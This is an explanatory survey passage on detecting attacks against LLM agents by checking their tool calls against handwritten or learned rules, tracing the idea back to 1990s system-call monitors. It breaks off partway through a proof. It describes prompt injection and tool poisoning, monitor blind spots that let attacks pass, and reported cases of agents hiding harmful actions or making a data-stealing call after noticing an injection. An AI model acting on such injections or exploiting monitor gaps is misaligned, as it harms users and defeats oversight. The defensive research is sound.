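# Specification-based intrusion detection and learned rules for the tool calls of LLM agents

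## What does a monitor see when an AI agent uses tools?

An intrusion detection system monitors events in a computer or network for signs of attack. Many such systems compare events with a list of known attacks. In specification-based intrusion detection, an expert instead writes a specification of what a program may do, and the system reports every departure from it. In *On Preventing Intrusions by Process Behavior Monitoring*, Sekar, Bowen and Segal (1999) credit the idea to work by Ko and colleagues in the mid-1990s. Writing a specification requires no knowledge of particular attacks, so the system can detect attacks that nobody has seen before.

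Since 2025, several research groups have applied a similar idea to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out through outside services. Their systems record what an agent normally does, derive rules from the record, and check later actions against those rules. How well this can work depends first on what the record contains.

### The agent loop and the gateway

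*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) motivates a monitor named Praetor with the example of a customer-service agent that has three tools: `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`. A run begins when the model receives a request, such as to answer a new ticket, along with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of the available tools. The model has no direct access to the ticket system, so to read the ticket it produces a tool call, a structured request that consists of a tool name and arguments, here `read_ticket` and a ticket number.

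The software around the model sends this call to the right service and adds the response to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another call, perhaps `write_summary`, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or runs out of room for more text. Whatever a tool returns can therefore influence every later call.

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering tools and sending calls to the servers that offer them. The NSA's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services.

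An operator can place a gateway between the agent and the services, a program that receives each call before the service does and can log it, forward it or stop it. Dang puts a monitor there because the services act only on the calls that the agent emits, and an attacker may manipulate the model that produces those calls. Sekar, Bowen and Segal made much the same argument about ordinary programs in 1999. A hijacked program can do almost no damage except through system calls, its requests to the operating system, so a monitor that intercepts them can in principle catch nearly everything. A gateway that only raises an alarm is a detection system in the strict sense, but most monitors for AI agents aim at prevention, which means they also stop the call.

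The protocol partly determines what a gateway can check. In the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the tool's name is in a header of the web request, where a gateway can read it without opening the message body. The arguments stay in the body, though a server's developer can have individual ones copied into headers. The specification advises against doing this for passwords, keys and personal data. A gateway that reads only headers could therefore detect that an email call followed a ticket call, but often not the email's recipient.

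The July version also removed protocol-level sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to relate one call to the next. A monitor that checks the order of calls must itself determine which calls belong together.

### What a trace contains and what it leaves out

The record that such a monitor works from is the tool-call trace, the ordered list of tool calls in one session. Dang defines it as a finite sequence of pairs:

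τ = ⟨(t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂), …, (tₖ, pₖ)⟩

Each tᵢ is a tool name from the agent's fixed set of tools, and pᵢ holds the arguments of that call. In an ordinary run, the customer-service agent calls `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`, in that order, with arguments that include a ticket number, a text and an email address. Sekar, Bowen and Segal used the same form earlier for system calls, representing each one as an event with a name and a list of arguments. They wrote rules about sequences of these events and about the argument values. Rules for agents likewise divide into order rules, which restrict which tools may follow which, and argument rules, which restrict the values that a call may carry.

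Dang's definition leaves out tool responses, though some logs keep them. It also leaves out the user's request, so if a customer-service manager asks the agent to forward a ticket to an outside lawyer, the trace shows an email to an unfamiliar address but not the instruction that made it legitimate.

The monitor doesn't see the model's reasoning either. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which might reveal why they made a call. But the leading providers typically do not show users the raw text (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

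A monitor does not see the purpose of a call, and this omission is the hardest to repair. In one test scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, an assistant sorts a user's email. An attacker's message induces the assistant to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its report, so the user misses the deadline. Such an assistant routinely marks messages as read. The harmful call has the same tool name as the harmless ones and the same kind of argument, a message identifier. Only somebody who knew what the message was about could tell them apart.

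### Prompt injection and poisoned tools

The email scenario is an example of prompt injection, in which text gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the agent as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the agent reads the text in data, such as a web page, a code file or a customer's ticket, while working for someone else. Indirect injection matters more for monitors of tool calls because the user is honest, the agent's software is intact, and the attacker needs no access to either.

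Dziemian and colleagues used a public competition, run with several AI companies and government institutes in Britain and the United States, to measure how often attacks on AI agents succeed. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, roughly 3%. For most scenarios, success meant that the agent carried out the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer to the user. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

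These figures are a poor guide to how often attacks on agents succeed in daily use, because participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, knew the exact call they had to provoke, and could try again as often as they liked. The concealment is more informative. Most agent software shows users a history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues judge these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively, which is a fair argument for having a program check them.

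An attacker can also place instructions in the tools themselves. Before an agent can use a tool, the agent's software loads the tool's description, which is free text written by the tool's publisher, into the model's input. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when that text contains hidden instructions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) extends the term to argument descriptions and tool responses, since all of these reach the model unchecked.

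A tool with a poisoned description can affect an agent without being called, so it may never appear in a trace. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the model processes the descriptions of all loaded tools to choose among them, so a hidden instruction in one description can steer calls to other, trustworthy tools. A monitor that logs only tool calls would then record the calls to those trustworthy tools but not the description that caused them.

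Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 poisoning scenarios on 18 models through 12 frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests. For the nine core frameworks the rate was between 23% and 26%, and an inspection of the code found no deliberate defence in any of the twelve. On this evidence, frameworks give operators very little protection. The rate varied far more between models, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

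They also observed that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the data-stealing call anyway. The trace of such a run would contain the call but not the remark.

### Three families of intrusion detection

To judge a trace, a monitor has to compare it with something. *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) sorts detection methods into three families by what they compare the trace with.

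In signature-based detection, also called misuse detection, analysts turn each known attack into a pattern, and the monitor reports whatever matches. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a signature for a malicious email attachment named "freepics.exe". The signature misses the same file if it is renamed "freepics2.exe". The method detects catalogued attacks accurately but does poorly on others.

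Anomaly detection requires a record of the system's behaviour during a period without attacks. A learning program condenses the record into a profile of normal behaviour, and the monitor reports deviations from it. This can reveal new attacks, but it can also flag legitimate activity that is missing from the record. Scarfone and Mell mention a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, its next run sets off an alarm. A worse error occurs when an attack takes place during the training period, because the profile then includes the attack as normal.

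In specification-based detection, someone who knows what a program is for, from manuals or technical standards, writes down its legitimate behaviour, and the monitor reports deviations. Scarfone and Mell describe a similar method called stateful protocol analysis. In a file-transfer session, for instance, a user who has not yet logged in should issue only a few commands, such as asking for help or giving a password, and any other command at that stage is suspicious. Rare but legitimate behaviour causes no alarm as long as the specification covers it. Writing the specification takes time, and Sekar, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that putting less effort into it means missing more attacks.

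*Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020), a survey, instead treats specification-based detection as the branch of anomaly detection in which people define normal behaviour by hand. It considers the method impractical for databases because the obvious way to write the specification would be to list every legitimate query. *Deep transfer learning for intrusion detection in industrial control networks* (2023) likewise finds that specification-based and anomaly detection share one basic idea and differ in whether a human expert or machine learning defines normal behaviour.

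The recent monitors for AI agents enforce explicit rules, as a specification-based system does, but infer them from recorded runs, as an anomaly detector does. "Learned specification" is a convenient name for these rules, but it can obscure the distinction that Sekar, Gupta and colleagues drew between a written specification, which describes legitimate behaviour, and a profile, which describes previously observed behaviour.

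### An email without a summary

Suppose a customer's ticket contains an injected instruction, and the agent reads it, skips the summary, and immediately emails the attacker. The tool names in the trace are `read_ticket`, `send_email`. This example is Dang's illustration, not a test result, but it shows clearly how the three families differ.

Ordinary access control would not help, because the agent is allowed to send email. Sekar, Bowen and Segal distinguish access control, which limits a program to the rights it needs, from intrusion detection, which checks that the program uses those rights as intended. A signature-based monitor would probably accept the run too, because the call is well formed and matches no known pattern unless the attacker's address or wording is already on a list.

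An anomaly detector would report the email if a summary had come first in all the recorded runs, and Praetor would block the call for the same reason. A specification-based monitor would also report it if its author had written the order rule that a summary must precede every email. A specification that only listed the three permitted tools would miss the attack.

The two monitors handle harmless exceptions differently. Suppose the agent occasionally sends a customer an acknowledgement without a summary. The anomaly detector raises a false alarm if its record contains no such run. Whoever writes the specification can foresee this case and allow it, but then the order rule no longer catches the attacker's email, and an argument rule about recipients must catch it instead. Even without this exception, the order rule catches only attacks that break the usual order.

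A monitor can therefore produce false positives, where it reports or blocks legitimate behaviour, and false negatives, where it accepts an attack.

| | Legitimate run | Run under injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor accepts** | Correct: the customer gets a reply | False negative: the email goes to the attacker |
| **Monitor reports or blocks** | False positive: the customer waits, or staff check a harmless run | Correct: staff learn of the email, or the gateway stops it |

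Scarfone and Mell note that no system eliminates both false positives and false negatives, and that reducing one usually increases the other. Shaikh and Montaruli give a small example using a signature-based scanner, which searches tool descriptions for suspicious text patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 poisoning scenarios and missed the other 25. It also rejected nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Both results are needed to judge the scanner, since one that rejected every description would miss no attacks.

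Many tests of agent monitors report the attack success rate, which is not the same as the monitor's false negative rate. An attack can fail because the monitor stopped it or because the model never followed the injected instruction. With Claude Fable 5, tool poisoning succeeded in 0.4% of the tests, although no framework had a deliberate defence against it. Tests of a monitor on that model would report a very low attack success rate even if the monitor accepted every call.

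## How does specification-based intrusion detection decide what a program may do?

The earliest specification-based monitors watched privileged Unix programs. Most programs run with the rights of the user who starts them, but a *setuid root* program runs with the rights of the superuser, who can read and change anything on the machine. The password-changing program works this way because it must write to a file that ordinary users cannot modify. If such a program has a flaw, an attacker may be able to use its rights for something else.

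These flaws are hard to eliminate. *Survivable Active Networks* (Bowen, Segal and Sekar, 2001) gives the example of the buffer overflow, which arises when a program copies an input into memory without checking its length. Developers can easily avoid this mistake, yet new applications still contained it more than a decade after attackers first exploited it.

*Automated detection of vulnerabilities in privileged programs by execution monitoring* (Ko, Fink and Levitt, 1994) starts from the observation that privileged programs may be flawed, but their intended behaviour is limited and benign. For example, a mail program has no reason to replace the password file. Someone who knows a program's job can therefore describe what it may do without knowing its flaws.

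### Writing the specification

In his doctoral thesis, *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System* (1996), Ko reports writing specifications for about 15 privileged programs. Some were setuid root programs, and others were servers that the superuser normally starts. Ko and his advisers, Manfred Ruschitzka and Karl Levitt, published a shorter account in 1997.

In *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, Ko (1995) usually listed the operations that a program needs for its job and allowed only those. He drew the list from the program's function, the site's security policy and general security principles. A specification can also cover a single property, such as that two programs never edit the same file at once, or start from a weakness that its author already suspects.

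Ko's monitor compared these specifications with the audit trail, the operating system's log of events. A typical record contained the operation, the process that performed it, the user and the file, but not the program's name. The monitor therefore kept a table of which program each process was running, and updated it whenever a process started another process or switched programs. The task is similar for a gateway that has to work out which tool calls belong to one session.

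### A specification for rdist

The rdist utility keeps copies of files identical across several machines. To update a file, it creates a temporary file on the receiving machine, writes the new contents into it, sets its owner and permissions to match the original, and renames it to replace the old copy. A flaw in some versions let an ordinary user redirect the permission change to any other file. Attackers redirected it to the system's command shell and obtained a shell with superuser rights.

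Ko's first specification for rdist accepts a run if every operation in it satisfies one of these clauses:

| Operation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open a file for reading | Every user may read the file, or this run of rdist created it |
| Open a file for reading and writing | It is a device file, such as a terminal |
| Create a file, a directory or a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) | The new item is in the temporary directory or in the home directory of the user who started rdist |
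| Change a file's owner | This run created the file, and the new owner is that user |
| Change a file's permissions | This run created the file |
| Rename a file | This run created the old name, and the new name is in that user's home directory |

The first two clauses cover what rdist has to read and its communication with devices. The third limits where it can put new files. When rdist creates a file, the monitor adds the file's inode number, which the file system uses to identify it, to a list. The monitor checks this list when applying the clauses on owners and permissions, and checks a similar list of names when applying the renaming clause.

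The home directory condition is a compromise. Ideally the specification would allow only the files that the user asked rdist to update, but that request is in an input file whose contents the audit trail omits.

Suppose a user updates a file called `data` in their home directory. Rdist creates a temporary file there, `rdista768`, and the monitor records its inode number, say 812. When rdist then changes the permissions of file 812, the monitor accepts the operation because 812 is on its list. In a simulated attack, Ko's monitor instead received a record of rdist changing the permissions of file 4149, a command shell. The monitor reported a violation because this run of rdist had not created that file. The clause uses the inode number because a file name can come to point to a different file, which this attack exploited.

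The attack also broke the clause on owners, and the monitor reported that violation first, less than a tenth of a second after it occurred. By then rdist had already changed the shell's permissions.

Ko's second specification for rdist adds rules about the order of operations. For each updated file, the server must create the temporary file, set its permissions and owner, and then either rename it or delete it. Every step must apply to the same inode number. This specification would reject a run that renamed the file before changing its permissions, which the first specification accepts. Ko notes that writing it required a fairly good knowledge of how the rdist server works. Either specification would have caught the known attack.

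### Specifications as grammars

Ko wrote his specifications as formal grammars. A grammar in this sense is a finite set of rules that determines which sequences of symbols are well formed, and here the symbols are operations. If L(G) is the set of sequences that a grammar G generates, the monitor accepts a trace τ when τ ∈ L(G) and reports a violation otherwise. L(G) is the specification's permitted set, all the traces that it accepts, including many that no run has ever produced. The central rule for rdist is very short:

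⟨rdist⟩ → ⟨valid_op⟩ ⟨rdist⟩ | nothing

One rule defines a run of rdist as either empty or a valid operation followed by the rest of the run. Further rules define the valid operations. Checking a trace then means parsing it, much as a compiler parses a program to see whether it is well formed.

A simple grammar could require a permission change to follow the creation of a file, but it could not require both operations to act on the same file when the number of possible files is unlimited. Ko therefore devised *parallel environment grammars*, which add variables and small pieces of code that run when the parser recognises an operation. One such variable is the list of files created by rdist. When a condition fails, the code reports a violation and the parser continues, so one attack could produce two reports.

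These grammars can also describe several processes at once. Ko's example is the file of encrypted passwords, which a user changes through the program `passwd` and an administrator can edit directly in the text editor `vi`. If both do so at the same time, one change may overwrite the other. The specification has a separate set of rules for each program and a counter that they share:

1. The counter starts at 0.
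2. When either program opens the password file to change it, the monitor checks that the counter is 0 and raises it to 1.
3. When that program has finished its change, the monitor lowers the counter to 0.
4. If the other program opens the file while the counter is 1, the monitor reports a violation.

Ko tested this by opening the file in `vi` as the superuser and running `passwd` as an ordinary user. The monitor reported the violation about 0.05 seconds after `passwd` opened the file. Each program did only what it normally does, so a monitor that checked them separately would have accepted both.

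The monitor runs one parser for each process. Since one parser may be ahead of another, a parser that needs to synchronise waits until all the others have reached records with later times. Otherwise the counter could reflect the speed of the parsers instead of the order of events.

### Why it can catch attacks on unknown flaws

One example is the finger service, which returns information about a computer's users. A parent process receives each request and starts a child process to answer it. Under Ko's specification, the parent may read public files and start child processes. The child may read public files, run the finger program and write to a terminal.

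In 1988 the Internet Worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, exploited a flaw in the finger service to run a copy of itself. That violates the specification, which allows the service to run only the finger program. The specification doesn't refer to the flaw, so an administrator could have written it before anyone discovered the flaw. It would also catch an attack that used a different flaw to run a program other than finger.

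Specification-based detection relies on attacks making a program do something outside its job. Ko found that most known attacks on privileged programs did this, but an attack that uses only operations the specification permits would go undetected.

Ko's tests don't establish how well the method handles unknown flaws, because he already knew of the attacks that the monitor detected on `rdist` and the mail programs `sendmail` and `binmail`. The specification for `binmail` targets a known flaw, allowing almost any operation except the interference with a temporary file that the flaw makes dangerous. Ko said his specifications for setuid root programs could catch every attack on those programs that he knew of, but that nobody could guarantee they would catch all possible attacks.

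### Stopping a call before it takes effect

If an alarm comes after rdist has changed the shell's permissions, an administrator has to clean up after the attack. Ko suggested that the operating system could use his parser to refuse forbidden operations. Sekar and Uppuluri (1999) made prevention their main aim in *Synthesizing Fast Intrusion Prevention/Detection Systems from High-Level Specifications*.

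One specification language expresses rules about the order and arguments of system calls as patterns over sequences of those calls. A compiler turns the patterns into a program that checks each system call before the operating system carries it out.

The monitored program waits for every check, so a slow monitor would slow the program down. Sekar and Uppuluri report that their matching algorithm in most cases takes a constant amount of time per call, regardless of the number or length of the patterns.

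Bowen and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for Linux. When a call violates the specification, the monitor can shut down the application, or move it to an isolated environment and deceive the attacker to collect evidence. Their specifications can describe unacceptable events as well as acceptable ones, so whoever writes one can add a pattern for a known attack to a description of normal behavior.

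False positives matter more for such a monitor because each one interrupts legitimate work. Bowen and colleagues expected few of them, since a specification can allow legitimate behaviour that rarely occurs.

### Tests on the DARPA data

Uppuluri and Sekar (2001), in *Experiences with Specification Based Intrusion Detection*, tested this expectation in two evaluations sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One was a live exercise with the Air Force Research Laboratory in 1999, and the other used records that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced that year for comparing intrusion detection systems.

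Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe these records in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. A test network generated traffic resembling that of a government site with hundreds of users and thousands of machines. The organisers launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against Unix and Windows NT machines while recording three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. The attacks in the Unix audit records included buffer overflows in system programs, misuse of file-transfer servers and password guessing.

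Uppuluri and Sekar concluded that their specifications detected known and unknown attacks with a very low rate of false positives, and took only modest effort to develop. Their result is better evidence than Ko's three attacks because other people designed the test.

The low rate of false positives is harder to interpret. The ordinary activity in the Lincoln Laboratory records was simulated, and real users may do odd things that the simulation's designers did not anticipate. A low rate on these data was also not unique to handwritten specifications. Lippmann and colleagues report false alarm rates below ten a day in their evaluation of systems from eight sites.

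### Deriving the specification from source code

In 2001 David Wagner and Drew Dean proposed generating the specification automatically through static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. The analysis finds every place in the source code where the program can make a system call and works out which calls can come next. Where the code branches, the analysis usually cannot determine which branch a run will take, so it includes both.

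The result is an automaton, a set of states connected by transitions. Each state stands for a position in the program and each transition for a system call. The monitor begins at the program's starting position and, after every call, keeps track of all the positions the program could have reached through its calls so far. If no possible position is left, the program has made a call that its code does not allow at that point, and the monitor raises an alarm.

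The analysis aims to guarantee that the model accepts every trace the code can produce in a correct run. This would rule out false positives, which are traces from correct runs that the model rejects. The guarantee holds only if the analysis has found every path and the program that runs is the one that was analysed. A program that loads additional code while running, for instance, could legitimately make calls that are missing from the model.

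M may be much larger than C, however. Suppose a server has a function that writes a line to a log. One part of the server opens a file, calls this function and closes the file. Another part gives up its superuser rights, calls the same function and starts a second program. The server can then produce two traces:

- open, write, close
- give up rights, write, start program

A simple automaton contains the log function only once. It does not record which part of the server called the function, so after the write it allows a return to either part. It therefore also accepts the trace *open, write, start program*, in which the server starts the second program without first giving up its superuser rights. No correct run produces this trace, but an attacker who has taken control of the server might, and the monitor would not detect it.

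Wagner and Dean's more precise model is a *pushdown automaton*, which adds a stack that records where each function has to return. It would reject the third trace. But the monitor sees only system calls, so it has to infer which functions the program has entered and left. It may have to track many possible stacks at once, which can be very slow. Giffin, in *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection*, says the most precise models of this kind take too much computation to be practical.

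Later researchers tried to reduce this slowdown. *Formalizing Sensitivity in Static Analysis for Intrusion Detection* attributes it to the many possible stacks and presents a model that removes the ambiguity by using more information about the running program. Giffin derives models from compiled programs, so the method doesn't need source code, but it does not suit interpreted languages.

A model derived from code describes what the program can do, which is not always what its users want it to do. In the attack on rdist, the program changed a file's permissions at the usual point, but on the wrong file. A model that contained only the order of the calls would accept this. Ko's first specification for rdist has almost no rules about order, but it rejects the change because Ko knew that rdist should not change files it did not create.

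### The price of writing by hand

Ko did not find it hard to list the operations a privileged program needs, because most of these programs have one specific job. *Specification-based Techniques* describes similar specifications for mail, printing, file-transfer and web servers.

A specification is harder to write when a program's legitimate operations depend on its input. Ko considered it infeasible to specify a command interpreter only by its system calls and the files it opens, because it runs whatever the user types. Some specifications also have to differ between sites. One administrator may let a web server read any file a visitor requests, while another may want to restrict it to certain directories.

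In Ko's prototype, a programmer also had to turn each grammar into a parser by hand, which Ko called tedious and time-consuming for long specifications. Sekar and Uppuluri's compiler removed that step, but somebody still had to write the patterns, and long lists of system-call patterns are hard to read and maintain.

Researchers' estimates of the effort needed to write specifications by hand tend to match the method they favour. Uppuluri and Sekar, who wrote theirs by hand, called the effort modest. Ben-Cohen and Wool (2008), whose Linux monitor *Korset* derives its models by static analysis, called handwritten models tedious and demanding. Both may be right, since writing specifications for 15 stable programs with narrow jobs takes much less work than covering everything on a machine and revising the specifications after every update.

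Static analysis avoids most of this work, but it works only if the code determines which call can follow which. In an LLM agent, the model chooses each tool call at run time, so the agent's source code may show which tools are available but not the order in which the agent will use them.

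## Can the specification be learned from observed behaviour?

When a program's code doesn't determine what it will do next, and nobody has time to write down what it should do, people can still run it and record what it does. Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico tried this with Unix programs in the 1990s. They modelled their method on the immune system, which has to tell the body's own molecules from foreign ones. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) contrast their method, which traces normal runs, with Ko's, which works out a specification from the program's code.

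Researchers usually classify such methods as anomaly detection. *Host-based Bottleneck Verification Efficiently Detects Novel Computer Attacks* (Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues, 1999) groups Forrest's method with statistical profiles of users under that heading, and reserves the term "specification-based" for monitors with written rules, such as Ko's.

The two approaches also differ in what they aim to accept. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, distinguish normal behaviour from legal behaviour, which is everything the program can properly do. A program that runs out of disk space may execute legal error-handling code, but they still want an alarm because an administrator should know. They object to Ko's written specifications mainly because these could easily include behaviour that is legal but not normal.

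Let I be the set of traces that a program is meant to produce, O the set of recorded traces, and P the set permitted by the rules learned from O. A learner usually ensures that P contains all of O. Legitimate traces outside P cause false positives, and traces in P but outside I are misbehaviour that the monitor accepts. An expert writes P by thinking about I, but a learner has only O, so how closely P matches I depends on what O contains and how the learner generalises from it.

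### Short windows of system calls

Almost every run of a substantial program produces a new trace, so a learner that accepted only complete traces it had seen before would be useless. Forrest and colleagues noticed that the order of system calls over short stretches varies much less. The calls are at fixed places in the code, so a branch or loop changes the overall sequence but often leaves the local order intact.

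Their program therefore slides a window along each training trace, one call at a time, and builds a database. The 1996 version stores pairs, recording which calls have followed a given call at distance one, two, three and so on. The 1998 version stores whole windows. Both ignore the calls' arguments. To check a new trace, the monitor slides the same window along it and counts mismatches, which are pairs or windows missing from the database.

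Suppose a program has produced two traces during training. In one run it copied a file, and in the other it exchanged a message with another computer:

- open, read, write, close
- connect, read, send, close

With windows of two calls, the database contains six entries: *open, read*; *read, write*; *write, close*; *connect, read*; *read, send*; and *send, close*. If the program later produces the trace *open, read, send, close*, it has opened a file and sent the contents to another computer. It never did this during training and perhaps never should, but the monitor accepts the trace because all three of its windows are in the database.

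Windows of three calls would reveal it, since *open, read, send* is new. They are also stricter with harmless traces, such as one from copying a longer file that takes two reads:

| New trace | Mismatches with windows of two | Mismatches with windows of three |
|---|---|---|
| open, read, send, close (sends a file) | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| open, read, read, write, close (copies a longer file) | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

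With windows of two, the monitor makes both errors, accepting the trace that sends a file and flagging the longer copy. Windows of three can also miss a trace that sends a file. If both training runs had contained two reads in a row, the database would hold every three-call window of *open, read, read, send, close*, so the monitor would accept that trace. In general, a monitor using windows of k calls cannot relate the calls after a shared stretch of k − 1 calls to the calls before it.

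### Results on sendmail and lpr

Forrest and colleagues tested the idea mainly on the mail program `sendmail`, which they chose because its behaviour is varied and it had several documented flaws. They sent it 112 artificial messages that varied in properties such as length, content and destination, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new sequences appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. The database had to be small because if normal use produced every possible sequence, no sequence could be flagged as abnormal.

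With that window, three successful attacks on `sendmail` and one on the printing program `lpr` caused mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of the comparisons. The percentages are low because most of a trace looks normal even during an attack. Ordinary messages produced no mismatches, but Forrest's group had kept adding mismatches to the database until none remained. The experiment therefore shows that attacks can produce unfamiliar sequences, but provides very little evidence about false positives.

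Hofmeyr and colleagues used whole windows of ten calls and added the file-transfer server `ftpd`. The databases were still small, with 1,318 windows for `sendmail`, 1,017 for `ftpd` and 198 for `lpr`. Since a count of mismatches grows with the length of the trace, they also measured how strange the strangest window was. If N is the database and d(w, v) is the number of positions in which windows w and v differ, then the distance of a window from normal is

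d_min(w) = min { d(w, v) : v ∈ N }

and the anomaly signal of a trace is the largest such distance, divided by the window length k. In the small example, *open, read, send* differs from *open, read, write* in one position of three, which gives a signal of 1/3.

Four of the five successful attacks they tested had signals between 0.5 and 0.7. The fifth, which abused an old mail alias, sometimes had a signal of only 0.2, meaning that its most unusual window differed from a known one in just two of ten places. Such cases make a threshold hard to set. Ignoring small distances can reduce false alarms, but it enlarges the permitted set. In the example with windows of three, an operator who ignored a distance of one would accept the trace that sends a file.

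Hofmeyr's group measured false positives by tracing `lpr` in ordinary use for two weeks on 77 machines at MIT and for 13 weeks on one machine in New Mexico. A database built from 700 randomly chosen MIT print jobs produced about one false positive per hundred jobs, or two a day. Doubling the number of training jobs halved the rate. The group had only one attack on `lpr` to test against and set the threshold so that the monitor just caught it. They acknowledge that a monitor that had to catch several different attacks might need a stricter threshold and raise more false alarms.

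They found an unusual circumstance behind each false positive they investigated. For example, somebody had tried to print on a machine without the necessary device file, or had sent a job so large that it filled the disk. They argue that these two alarms were not really false, because both pointed to a fault that needed fixing. A specification in Ko's style would presumably have accepted both runs, since `lpr` did nothing outside its job. Whether an alarm is a false positive can therefore depend on whether the monitor is meant to enforce legitimate or usual behaviour.

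The databases from the two universities also differed. Both sites ran the same version of `lpr` on the same operating system, yet in one comparison their databases shared only 141 windows, 40% of New Mexico's and 29% of MIT's. Both databases detected the attack, but each reflected local printing habits at least as much as the purpose of `lpr`. Forrest's group welcomed this variety, reasoning that an attack missed at one site might be detected at another.

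### Do more elaborate models do better?

A list of windows is a crude model, and by the late 1990s several groups had tried machine learning on the same kind of data. In 1999 Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, compared four methods on traces from eight programs, many of them recorded in ordinary use. Three of the methods work on windows, here of six calls:

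| Method | What counts as a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Window list | A window that is missing from the database |
| Window list with frequencies | A window that is missing, or that made up less than 0.001% of the training data |
| RIPPER, a program that learns rules | A window whose last call contradicts a reliable rule about what follows the earlier calls |
| Hidden Markov model | A call that the model could produce only through an improbable step |

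A hidden Markov model has unobserved internal states, each with its own probabilities for the program's next call and for the next state. Most of the models in this comparison had about 40 states, roughly one for each distinct system call that a program used.

For the three window-based methods, the monitor raised an alarm when enough mismatches occurred within 20 calls, because mismatches from real attacks tend to come in bursts.

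Warrender and colleagues chose thresholds at which each method detected at least 95% of the attacks on average, and then compared false positives. The window list with frequencies consistently did worst. A few sequences, such as the alternating reads and writes in a long print job, accounted for so much of the data that other normal sequences looked suspiciously rare. None of the other three methods was best on every program. The hidden Markov models were the most accurate on average, but training one on the largest data set took about two months, while each of the other methods took a few hours.

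The result is imprecise. A single misplaced call counts as several mismatches for the methods that compare windows of calls but only one for the hidden Markov model, which biases the count in that model's favour. A different choice of training traces could also have changed some of the rankings. However, false positive rates varied much more between programs than between methods, by several orders of magnitude. Warrender's group concluded that which data a monitor records matters more than how it analyses them.

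They also give an example of how the models generalise. Suppose a program makes the same call once, three times or four times in a row during training. A hidden Markov model will probably accept two in a row as well, while a window list will report some mismatches. In their data, mismatches of this kind were always false positives, so the hidden Markov model was right to accept these sequences. But it could also accept a sequence that joins the beginning of one normal run to the end of another, because one of its states may stand for several places in the program.

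### Learning an automaton

Automata can represent loops and longer-range order without a fixed window. *Two state based approaches to Program based Anomaly Detection* describes earlier work in which researchers grouped common sequences of calls into larger units by hand, then built automata from those units. The paper replaces that approach with fully automatic methods and compares them with a window-based method.

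An automaton is hard to learn from traces because a trace records the calls but not the states between them. Given the trace *open, read, read, write*, a learner must either treat the two reads as repetitions of a loop or treat them as separate steps. Merging the states around the reads produces an automaton that accepts any number of reads, and therefore files of any length, while keeping the states separate produces one that accepts exactly two reads.

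In 2001 Sekar, Bendre and colleagues, in *A fast automaton-based method for detecting anomalous program behaviors*, challenged the prevailing view that learning automata was computationally expensive. Their method records each system call with the location in the program's code that it came from, and uses that location as the automaton's state. The learner can then distinguish a loop from separate steps by checking whether two reads came from the same location.

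After training on a single file that took two reads, such an automaton would accept the longer copy in the example above, and any larger number of reads. It would also reject the trace that sends a file, provided that the program reads files and network messages from different places in its code. If both tasks use one shared routine, the automaton can confuse them, as a simple automaton derived from source code does. Tool-call traces contain no code locations, so a learner for AI agents needs another basis for merging states.

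### Why examples of good behaviour are not enough

All of these learners work only from examples of acceptable behaviour. Linguists ask the same kind of question about how anyone could learn a language from correct sentences alone, and E. Mark Gold gave a mathematical answer in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). A language here is a set of sequences, so the traces that a program is meant to produce also form a language.

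In Gold's model, a learner receives an endless stream of example sequences from an unknown language. The examples contain no errors, and every sequence in the language eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again, even if it cannot detect when this has happened. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages that finite automata can describe form such a class.

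The proof uses a sequence of examples chosen to mislead the learner. Suppose a program opens a file, reads it in blocks and closes it. The possible languages include L₁, in which it reads exactly one block; L₂, in which it reads one or two; and so on, as well as L∞, in which it can read any number.

1. Show the learner traces with one read until it guesses L₁. It must do so eventually, or it fails when L₁ is the right answer.
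2. Add traces with two reads, and continue with traces of both lengths until it guesses L₂, which it must do for the same reason.
3. Continue in this way with three reads, four reads and so on.

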